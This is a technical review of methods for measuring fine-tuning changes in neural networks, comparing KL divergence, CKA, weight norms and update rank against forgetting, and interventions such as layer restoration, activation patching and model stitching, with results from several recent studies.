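An update that shifts every output by the same vector has the same effect as activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to its activations instead of editing its weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* describes an activation update as a rank-one LoRA update restricted to a single direction. The paper works out when weight and activation updates match for small changes to a gated MLP. Shifting the input h by Δh has the same effect as changing W_gate and W_up if ΔW_gate·h = W_gate·Δh and ΔW_up·h = W_up·Δh. But a change in W_down has no corresponding input shift, so the paper adds its adapters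 after the whole block.

These adapters had 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model. On average across tasks and models, their accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. The change an adapter makes depends on the input and can use more than one direction, so this is evidence about small, low-rank changes in general, not only about constant shifts. Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA with r = 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning is a more direct example of what rank-one updates can do.

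### Other inputs and later layers

Like the other measures, the weighted rank depends on the probe set. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) notes that compression methods usually estimate the inputs from one fixed dataset and apply the result to every prompt. In *Dynamic Context-oriented Decomposition for Task-aware Low-rank Adaptation*, dropping the 1,024 weakest components gave a perplexity of 6.35 on WikiText-2 when the inputs came from that dataset, but 8.69 when they came from Penn Treebank. Gu and colleagues found a smaller difference on WikiText-2, with a perplexity of 5.28 using inputs from the same dataset and 5.37 using inputs from C4, a collection of web pages.

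The weighted rank can also depend on whether the inputs come from the original or the fine-tuned model. If earlier layers now add 0.5 to the third coordinate of the toy inputs (±2, 0, 0, 0), and S is computed from these new inputs, update D has weighted rank 2 instead of 1 because part of its null-space drift now affects the layer's output. Computing M separately with each model's inputs would show the difference.

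Like the residual norm, the weighted rank treats all output directions as equally important. If the rest of the network depends only on the toy layer's first output, update C has no effect on the final output, yet its weighted rank is still 1.

Harder and colleagues raise the same objection to compression methods that look only at activations. Adding a measure of how much each weight influences the model's predictions lowered perplexity from 13.81 to 11.27 with 60% of the parameters. Three ways of estimating this influence all gave 11.27. Replacing the estimates with a constant gave 13.80, so the improvement came from the information about influence, not from the extra optimisation step.

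A similar correction is possible for the rank of an update. Let H be the average of δδᵀ over the probe set, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The matrix H^(1/2)·ΔW·S^(1/2) gives little weight to input directions that the layer rarely receives and to output directions that barely affect the loss. In the toy network that depends only on the first output, update B would have rank 1, and C and D would have rank 0.

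## Whether these measures predict behaviour

Measures of change in weights and activations can predict behaviour only if models with higher values also show larger changes in behaviour. Researchers test this by fine-tuning many models, computing the measures for each and comparing them with its test scores. Most of these studies measure forgetting, the loss of abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

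### Output KL divergence

The most successful predictor of forgetting so far uses a model's final outputs instead of its weights or activations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output y for the same input:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Here p is the old model and q the new one. If the old model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Swapping the models gives 0.37. The studies below mainly use the forward KL, which puts the old model first. For a language model, the divergence for a whole answer is summed over its tokens, so long answers tend to have higher values.

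The KL divergence is zero for any change that leaves the output probabilities unchanged, such as null-space drift on the chosen inputs, changes in two layers that cancel out, or a uniform shift of the logits. But like the earlier input-based measures, it depends on which inputs are chosen.

### Forgetting in a small image network

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why models forget less after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method, and tested candidates on a network small enough to train thousands of times.

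The network receives a picture of either a handwritten digit or clothing, and one extra input indicates which. For digits, any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and still have very different outputs. The researchers trained the network on 500 images of each kind, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

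They used five training methods. Two used reinforcement learning, one with a penalty on KL divergence and one without. Two were supervised, one with only the labels 0 and 1 and the other with 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The fifth used labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the network's original predictions. Each method produced about 500 networks across different learning rates and schedules, counting checkpoints saved during training.

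For each measure, the researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
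| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L2 norm weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 norm | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 norm | 0.52 |

The L2 distance between output probabilities predicted no better than the best weight norms, so comparing outputs does not by itself make a measure a good predictor. It is also surprising that the Fisher-weighted norm only equalled the spectral norm, because its weights came from the clothing images and so included information about what the network could lose.

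The activation distances are closely related to the in-network residual. If every run starts from the same network, the size of the old activations is the same for all of them, so dividing the distances by it would not change the fit. The fit was limited partly because the curves differed between training methods, so two networks whose activations had moved equally far could have forgotten different amounts. Within a single method, activation change may predict forgetting better than an R² of about 0.55 suggests.

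The table has no correlation for the rank of the update because every method produced full-rank updates, so the rank did not vary. The researchers report neither linear CKA nor any measure of effective rank, such as stable rank, for this experiment. They also looked at sparsity, the share of weights that do not change, but the sparse updates from reinforcement learning came only from 16-bit rounding.

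The fifth training method gives stronger evidence for KL than the curve does, because it changes the divergence deliberately. Suppose the original network gives an even digit a probability of 0.4 for label 0, 0.2 for label 4 and 0.4 for odd labels. The closest distribution that is always correct keeps the ratio between 0 and 4, so it gives label 0 a probability of two-thirds and label 4 a probability of one-third. Supervised training on such labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on the outputs of a network that had been through reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. These tests do not isolate KL completely, because the choice of labels probably also affected how far the weights and activations moved. They do show that the training algorithm was not the deciding factor.

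### KL divergence in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the KL test with Qwen2.5 3B, which they fine-tuned on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the drop from 0.96 to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They compared KL with weight and activation norms only on the image network, so how well those norms would predict forgetting in Qwen2.5 3B is unknown.

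One study compared the activations of fine-tuned language models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task with those of the original model. It used random Wikipedia paragraphs and a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also caused less forgetting, but with only two methods, anything that differs between them would appear to predict forgetting.

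*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across 18 runs. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.27 to compare with 0.71, although the 0.27 comes from a linear fit and the 0.71 from a quadratic one.

The runs covered two small models, three target tasks and three training methods: reinforcement learning, supervised training on the model's own correct answers, and supervised training on those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each cell below gives the KL divergence on the target task, followed by the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

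| Model and training | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (general knowledge) | Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, own answers | 52.4; 6.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 796.7; 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, larger model's answers | 61.1; 26.2 | 48.4; 28.9 | 1,254.7; 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, reinforcement learning | 2.6; 1.6 | 4.1; 0.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, own answers | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
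| Qwen2.5 1.5B, larger model's answers | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Much of the weakness of the pooled correlation comes from combining tasks whose KL values are on very different scales. Llama lost no points after reinforcement learning on Countdown, with a divergence of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after training on MMLU, with a divergence of 3.0. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the other two.

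Each of those higher figures is based on six runs and partly reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and the other runs. For Countdown, leaving out the two reinforcement learning runs turns the correlation slightly negative. The table also includes six pairs of runs that compare the two kinds of supervised training on the same model and task. In four of these pairs, the run with the higher KL forgot less. In these data, KL separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but poorly predicts which supervised run will forget more. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the disagreement between KL and forgetting may be noise.

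Evidence from a different kind of training is also mixed. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained chat models on new documents. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one collection, but on a biomedical collection its correlation with loss of instruction-following was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points.

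It was easier to predict which abilities would suffer. The more a task's score had risen during the original post-training, the more it fell after ordinary fine-tuning on the documents, with a correlation of about 0.9. Scores for instruction-following, mathematics and programming fell most, while those for general knowledge and several reasoning tests hardly changed. A single number for the whole model, such as a KL divergence or a weight norm, cannot show these differences between tasks.

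### Which inputs to measure KL on

KL divergence on the old task limits how much a model can forget. If each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, the average scores of two models can differ by at most the total variation between their outputs, and total variation is at most √(KL/2). An average divergence of 0.02 per answer, or 0.0001 per token for 200-token answers, therefore allows a loss of at most 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for language models, using the average divergence per token on text the old model generates for the old task.

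The studies by Shenfeld and Chen measured KL on the new task, where no such guarantee exists. Suppose the four-input toy layer is the last layer of a classifier, the new task uses only its first two input coordinates and an old task uses only the third. An update to the third column of the weights is null-space drift for the new task but entirely active for the old one, so the KL on the new task is zero however badly the update damages the old task. An update to the first column gives a large KL on the new task but causes no forgetting.

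*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* accordingly argues that limiting KL on the current task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. In the small image network, digits and clothing pass through the same hidden units, which may be why KL on one predicted damage to the other so well. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for the link between KL and forgetting. They measured KL on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before fine-tuning. When the abilities to protect are known, measuring KL on them directly is safer, as *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) does with its retention tasks.

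### Similar CKA, different damage

*Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026) tests CKA against behaviour on E5, a model that turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can find passages close to a query. E5 learned to do this through contrastive training, which moves the vectors of a query and its matching passage closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

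Some fine-tuning runs continued with contrastive training, and others used masked-word prediction, in which the model fills in hidden words. Two further versions of E5 had random changes to their weights. Tonmoy compared each version with the original on search queries from the MS MARCO dataset, using CKA and the average share of each query's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same. The last two columns give the change in search quality on two benchmarks, in points out of 100.

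| Change to E5 | CKA | Neighbours kept | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rank-4 update | 0.9998 | 97% | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.884 | 60% | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in all weights | 0.880 | 57% | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, full fine-tuning | 0.854 | 57% | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words from Wikipedia, LoRA | 0.820 | 48% | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words from MS MARCO, LoRA | 0.807 | 43% | −10.2 | −12.7 |

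Apart from the random rank-4 update, CKA stays between 0.81 and 0.88 while the loss on MS MARCO ranges from about 1 to 10 points. Tonmoy concludes that CKA and similar measures detect change but cannot predict its effect on performance.

The matching is only approximate, however, and the two most damaging updates also have the lowest CKA. This makes the test less conservative, not more so as Tonmoy holds, because CKA would be lower for the more damaging updates if it did predict damage. On MS MARCO, ranking the updates by CKA gives the same order as ranking them by loss, except that contrastive LoRA and random noise swap places. But in these figures the loss is far from proportional to the fall in CKA.

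Contrastive LoRA and random noise make the closest comparison. Their CKA scores are 0.884 and 0.880, but the noise lowered the score on NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark, by 6.6 points, and the LoRA update lowered it by 1.4. The probe set seems to explain part of this mismatch. Tonmoy also computed CKA on passages from NFCorpus, which gave 0.908 for contrastive LoRA, 0.893 for full contrastive fine-tuning and 0.864 for the noise. Masked-word training scored 0.768 and 0.738. On these passages, CKA ranks all six changes in the same order as their NFCorpus results. With so few cases this could be luck, but it is a good reason to compute CKA on inputs from the task of interest.

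Masked-word training was about equally harmful on Wikipedia and on the MS MARCO passages that contrastive training had used safely, so the training text was not the main cause of the damage. Tonmoy had preregistered this comparison and set a loss of at least 5 points as the threshold for blaming the training objective.

A second experiment gives better support for Tonmoy's conclusion. BERT, which was trained to predict masked words, is a poor search model and scores 7.0 on NFCorpus. Further masked-word training left 84% of neighbours in place and raised the score to 8.1, while contrastive training left only 32% in place and raised it to 22.9. The larger change therefore improved BERT far more, whereas the largest changes in E5 did the most harm. A measure of how much the activations changed can't distinguish improvement from harm.

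Measurements of behaviour can also mislead. Researchers often judge a model's activations by training a linear classifier on them. Tonmoy trained one to classify banking questions from E5's original activations. It scored 63.5% with 2,000 training examples and a fixed regularisation setting, and 92.05% with 10,000 examples and a setting chosen by cross-validation. During contrastive fine-tuning, the weaker classifier's accuracy rose by more than 14 points, while the stronger one's stayed at about 93%. Someone using only the weaker classifier would have reported a large improvement.

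### Why one random update is harmless and another destructive

The random rank-4 update had the same Frobenius norm in each layer as the contrastive LoRA update, but it left CKA at 0.9998 and search quality within the original model's margin of error. Altaf, by contrast, found that a random update the size of Qwen3-0.6B's whole post-training update cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 60% to about 5%.

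The main difference is probably the size of the updates. Each random update had the same norm as a trained one, which was a small LoRA update in Tonmoy's case and the full post-training update in Altaf's. The low rank of Tonmoy's update does not explain the difference, because the expected output change from a random update depends on its norm, not its rank.

Tonmoy's noise experiment supports this explanation. Random noise added to each weight, with a standard deviation of 16% of that weight's size, produced a relative weight change of about 0.16 and clearly harmed results on NFCorpus, so a large enough random update can damage the encoder too.

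The tasks also differ. To solve a mathematics problem, a language model has to write many tokens, and one early mistake can make the answer wrong. A search model only has to keep the right passages closer to the query than the wrong ones.

The harmless update also shows how much the direction of an update matters. At equal norm, the trained LoRA update lowered CKA by 0.116 and the random one by 0.0002. Since 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of a small change in the activations, the trained update moved them perhaps 20 to 30 times as far.

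### Earlier tests of similarity measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt propose a general way to test similarity measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They collect many sets of activations, take the one with the best score on some task as a reference, and use the measure to compute its distance from each of the others. A good measure should give larger distances where the scores differ more, so they evaluate each measure by the rank correlation between the distances and the differences in score.

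They first ran two simple tests of the measures. In one, they deleted the weakest principal components from BERT's last layer until the distance from the original exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. The distance measured by CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a sentiment classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance passed it at about 85% deleted, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA, a measure based on canonical correlation, at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

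PWCCA failed the other test. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initialisations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Its sensitivity to important changes is less informative because it is also sensitive to unimportant ones.

The main results come from nine larger tests. Six of them are below, with rank correlations (Spearman's ρ).

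| What varies between models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment classifier | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
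| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, image networks | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

Procrustes distance did better than CKA in four of the nine tests and worse in five. With Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, it did better in six. Its advantage was clear when Ding and colleagues deleted components or changed the fine-tuning seed, and where CKA did better, the margins were small. They recommend Procrustes as the more consistent choice and attribute its advantage to CKA's emphasis on the largest directions.

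The third row is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, all fine-tuned on the same sentence-inference data with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on pairs where the sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. The measures, computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, gave some indication of which copies would fail on these pairs.

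That success did not extend to the last three rows, where every correlation was below 0.25. The researchers suggested that accuracy varied less between these models, which would make any relationship harder to find. They could not confirm this explanation, and offered these cases as a challenge for new measures.

### The same outputs from different hidden layers

These correlations don't show whether a better measure of hidden activations could reliably predict outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that, for one simple kind of network, no measure of hidden activations can reliably predict outputs without further assumptions.

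Their network has two linear layers, so an input x produces hidden activations W₁x and outputs W₂W₁x. Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the best linear map from the training inputs to the desired outputs. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then every pair of weight matrices with the lowest possible training error has a first matrix of the form

W₁ = Q√S·Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The first term carries the information needed for the task, and Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. Pᵢ projects onto input directions that occur in the data but do not matter for the task, and Pᵤ onto directions that never occur in the data. Γ₂ can be any matrix, and Γ₁ almost any, as long as the second layer can still separate the useful signal from the rest. W₂ then undoes Q and cancels any interference from the second term.

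The third term is null-space drift. The first two terms do change the hidden activations on the training inputs, and they leave enough freedom for the hidden layer to arrange those inputs in almost any way without changing the outputs. The outputs can also change while the hidden activations stay the same, because replacing W₂ affects only the outputs.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs returns its input unchanged if both weight matrices are the identity. If the first layer instead divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10, and the second layer reverses this, the outputs stay the same. But on the earlier inputs, (±2, 0) and (0, ±1), CKA between the old and new hidden activations is 0.243. Deleting the first coordinate of the four-input toy layer gave the same score, so CKA cannot distinguish this harmless rescaling from a change that destroys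 most of the variation in the data.

The two networks do respond differently to noise. If small random errors affect the weights, the expected increase in error depends on

‖W₁X‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F²

when the noise in each layer has a suitable scale. This sum is 12 for the original network and about 300 for the rescaled one. The lowest possible value for this task is about 8.5, and Braun and colleagues prove that all networks that reach the minimum have the same similarity matrix for the training inputs. Their hidden activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Robustness to weight noise therefore restores the link between outputs and hidden structure.

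Two other plausible requirements, robustness to input noise and good performance on new data, depend only on the product W₂W₁, so they do not restrict how that product is split between the two layers.

The researchers also changed the weights of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, until the hidden activations of 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted class stayed the same for every training image. Davari and colleagues had earlier altered a network's CKA scores similarly, with almost no loss of accuracy.

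They also changed the digit network in ways that left its outputs exactly the same, such as duplicating hidden units or adding weights on input directions that the images never use. Duplicating units, rescaling them or adding useless ones made the network more sensitive to noise in the weights. Adding weights on unused directions did not, but it made the network more sensitive to noise in the inputs. Null-space drift can therefore leave outputs on clean data unchanged and still make a network less robust.

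The theorem covers all possible solutions, including those that training is unlikely to find. Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and usually stays near it, and training may favour solutions with small weights, which limit how much activations can vary without changing the function. Even so, the theorem rules out inferring a change in function directly from a change in activations. For example, the large changes in late-layer activations across 240 fine-tuning runs do not by themselves show that those layers caused changes in behaviour.

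### Equal weight change, unequal side effects

Weight norms also don't reliably predict behaviour. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) finds that, in models trained on a narrow task, updates of similar size can go with very different losses of general ability, which it calls a "drift paradox". Under fixed training conditions, task performance and general ability moved together along a single curve. Many methods meant to protect general ability only changed how fast a model moved along it. Preserving more general ability at the same task performance required updates in different directions.

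*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that small weight changes cannot guarantee small side effects. To see why in the linear case, suppose a model's output is θ·x, the weighted sum of its inputs, and fine-tuning has to raise the output for x = (10, 0) by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (0.1, 0), the smallest change that achieves this. The output for (8, 0) then rises by 0.8, even if that is unwanted. A penalty on weight movement cannot prevent this side effect without also preventing the intended change.

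For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues replace the input with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Side effects are unavoidable when the gradients on the fine-tuning examples overlap with directions that affect the outputs on other inputs. In their theorem, the average squared side effect is at least proportional to the product of the squared overlap and the average squared change on the fine-tuning examples.

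The theorem applies to training on a few examples with squared error when the weights stay close to their starting values, and it weakens as the number of examples grows. In the experiments, which cover linear and simple non-linear models, side effects followed the overlap, not the distance between inputs or the size of the weight change.

For a single linear layer, their measure of side effects is half the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over the inputs that fine-tuning should leave alone. The fixed-input residual uses the same quantity, so computing that residual on these inputs directly measures the side effects on the layer.

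## Testing a change by removing, projecting or replacing it

CKA, residual norms and effective rank describe a change, but they cannot show whether it causes a new behaviour. Testing causation requires an intervention, such as undoing the change or copying it into the original model.

### Restoring the original weights

The simplest intervention copies a layer's original weights back into the fine-tuned model. If the model gets worse at the new task, it depended on that layer's update. The opposite test adds only that layer's update to the original model. With A for accuracy, the two results are

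cost of removal = A(fine-tuned) − A(update removed)

recovery = [A(update alone) − A(original)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(original)]

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found that removing an update and applying it alone can give opposite impressions of its importance. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise 13 financial concepts in charts, and accuracy rose from 13.6% to 98.5%. Restoring the original value and output projections in the attention layers did not reduce accuracy. Yet applying only the updates to those projections raised the original model's accuracy to 82.2%, which is 81% of the full gain. The MLP updates alone recovered 99% of it. Either set could produce most of the gain, so when the researchers removed one, the other compensated. The removal test alone would have suggested that the attention updates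 had no effect.

Compensation was weaker on the harder task of telling 100 types of aircraft apart. Removing the attention updates lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, and removing the MLP updates lowered it by 12.7. Removing updates can also have an effect that doesn't show up in accuracy. In all five settings, including the charts, removing the attention updates narrowed the gap between the correct class's score and the best competing score.

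As a control, Liao and colleagues kept random subsets of the update with as many weights in each layer as the attention updates. The attention updates reduced the loss more than any of the ten random subsets in every setting. The subsets were not matched in norm, so part of the advantage could come from the attention weights having moved further.

A large drop in performance after removing a change can also be misleading. In the earlier example of two linear layers whose changes cancel, restoring only one layer breaks the network because nothing then cancels the change in the other.

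This could explain part of a result in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), which restored four layers at a time in 32-layer models. For four of five training sets, restoring the first four layers cut the score to between 2.8 and 21.6, while restoring any block between the fifth and the twenty-eighth layer left it between 53 and 60. The paper concludes that the lowest layers matter most for preserving the model's behaviour. But the later layers had adapted to the new first layers during training, so the drop may partly reflect a mismatch between the restored layers and the later ones. If applying only the first four layers' updates recovered the score, that would be better evidence that those updates contain something necessary for the task.

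The result also depends on the task. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B further on text in 32 languages, which damaged its reading comprehension. They then restored six layers at a time. The table numbers layers from 0 and shows the change relative to the fully trained model. ChrF measures translation quality by how closely the characters match a reference translation.

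| Layers restored | Reading comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |

Translation depends heavily on the updates to layers 27–32, which look irrelevant when judged by comprehension alone. The updates to layers 10–15 helped translation but harmed comprehension.

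Ahuja and Blevins also checked whether these results would hold if they froze the layers during training. They trained a separate model for each of five language families, and freezing layers 10–15 raised average comprehension from 69.6% to 71.2%, slightly above the original model's 69.9%. For translation they froze layers 5–10, the best window in the restoration test, but translation did not improve in three of the five families. Restoring a layer after training therefore does not perfectly predict the effect of freezing it, because the other layers learn differently when it is frozen.

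### Keeping only the active part or only the null part

The same approach works for parts of a layer's update. If P is the projector onto the used subspace, a model with weights W + ΔWP keeps only the active part of the update, and a model with weights W + ΔW(I − P) keeps only the null-space drift. If the first behaves like the fine-tuned model and the second like the original, the drift does not matter for the inputs tested.

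When P is exact, the null-only model must match the original on the probe set, so any difference there would point to a bug or to rounding. The test is informative on new inputs, or when P uses a cutoff that treats weakly used directions as unused.

In the toy layer, update D has an active part, C, and a null part, A. C alone reproduces the effect of D on the four probe inputs, but on the new input (0, 0, 1, 0) only A reproduces it.

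Keeping only the active parts may not reproduce the fine-tuned model, even on the probe set, because changes in earlier layers can activate the drift that was removed. Computing P from the layer's inputs in both the base and fine-tuned models makes the active parts reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly on the probe set. Any difference under the old P measures how much drift had become active.

A random projector of the same rank is a useful control, since removing any large part of an update may change behaviour. No study seems to have run this pair of tests on a fine-tuned language model. Qi and colleagues tested ΔW_null alone, and they defined "null" by the original weights rather than by the inputs.

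### Substituting activations

Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations with activations from another run. Usually both runs use the same model, one with a normal prompt and the other with a corrupted one. To study fine-tuning, researchers can instead run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) gives a procedure for models trained on human preferences:

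1. Take a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and compute the log-probability of the first minus that of the second.
2. Record the hidden states of both models at every layer.
3. Run one model again, replacing its hidden states at a single layer with the other model's.
4. Measure how far the difference in log-probability has moved.

If the fine-tuned model's hidden states move the original model towards the preferred answer, they carry something that contributes to the new behaviour. The paper calls this the causal contribution of the layer's activations, which is easy to mistake for the contribution of the layer's own update. Replacing every token's hidden state after layer 10 is the same as running the first ten layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, so the patch includes every change up to layer 10.

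*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds such hybrids from speech models by joining the original model's lower layers to the fine-tuned model's upper layers, and the reverse, at every possible boundary. Moving the boundary by one layer swaps only that layer's weights, so comparing neighbouring hybrids isolates the effect of that layer's update. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise patches weights to help find the source of information, whereas patching activations shows where that information starts to affect the output.

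A patch can also be limited to some directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model within a plane associated with a Fourier representation raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching along directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions were enough for about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Most of the useful change therefore lay outside the Fourier plane. But a patch at a fairly late layer may only transfer an answer that the fine-tuned model's earlier layers have already computed.

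Late updates may also work only with the fine-tuned early layers, which testing the late layers in a single model can't reveal. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests this by inserting the fine-tuned late layers after the original early layers and, separately, after the fine-tuned ones, then comparing the two effects. If the late layers added 5 points in the first case and 30 in the second, 25 points would depend on combining them with the fine-tuned early layers.

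The paper also warns that patching can mislead by creating activations outside the model's normal range or by opening normally dormant pathways. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

### Joining two models with a trained connector

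Patched activations may contain the right information in a form that the receiving layers cannot use. Stitching accounts for this by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, freezing both, and training a small connector between them, usually a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The connector can be trained to make the stitched model predict the correct labels, to make it reproduce the second model's normal predictions, or to match the activations that the second model's late layers normally receive.

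With a fine-tuned model, it makes sense to try the hybrid without a connector first. If that fails but a connector restores performance, the early layers have probably rearranged the information without losing it. If even a well-trained connector fails, they may have lost something that the late layers need. In the toy layer, a connector could reverse the 90-degree turn of update B but not recover the coordinate that C deletes. Stitching with a connector, like CKA, therefore does not detect a rotation that would disrupt an unchanged next layer.

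A connector can make very different models look alike. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* trained one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on pictures in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. Without those pixels, the second classifier did barely better than chance. Yet when a connector at a deep layer joined its earlier layers to the ordinary classifier's later ones, the combined model's predictions agreed closely with the ordinary classifier's, because the connector had learned to translate one model's cue into the other's. In other tests, connectors used pixel cues that neither model had seen in its own training.

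The paper addresses this by training the connector on artificial images. Each image starts as noise and is adjusted until the first model represents it almost exactly as it represents a real one. The second model may respond quite differently to the artificial image than to the real one, and the connector has to fit that response. With this training, agreement between the pixel classifier and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. The experiments cover only image classifiers.

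### Where activations changed and which components mattered

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, from September 2026, compares the parts of a model that change in fine-tuning with the parts that are causally important. It covers full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English-to-French translation.

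The change in CKA was largest in about the last tenth of the layers. The study also measured how much each attention head's attention pattern had changed. These changes extended over more of the network and varied with the model and task.

The researchers used edge attribution patching to find the important components in the fine-tuned models. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The researchers ran each prompt normally and with the key information masked (the sentiment words, the answer to the question, or the whole English sentence). They scored the model by the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. For each edge, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient of this score. The product estimates how much the score would change if the activation from the masked run replaced the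 normal one.

When they kept the 400 highest-ranked edges for each task and set every other edge to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. Replacing the activations on those 400 edges with activations from the masked prompts reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The highest-ranked edges therefore matter more than most, although replacing the activations on this many random edges also does a lot of damage.

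The important edges were concentrated in a few layers. They scored 0.40 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (evenly spread), lower than the attention changes. Most belonged to MLPs and attention heads. These heads had an overlap of at most 17% with the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.

The layers that changed most were generally not those with the most important edges. The paper calls the relationship weak, and its abstract describes the two as "largely uncorrelated", but the evidence is a comparison of plotted curves, with no correlation coefficient given for the layers.

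A more basic reason to expect poor agreement is that the ranking measures how much a component matters in the fine-tuned model, not how much its change matters. A layer that detected sentiment before fine-tuning could be essential to the task yet hardly change. The study is good evidence against using CKA to find the components a model relies on. It does not show whether the large late changes caused the improvement on the task, which could be tested by restoring those layers.

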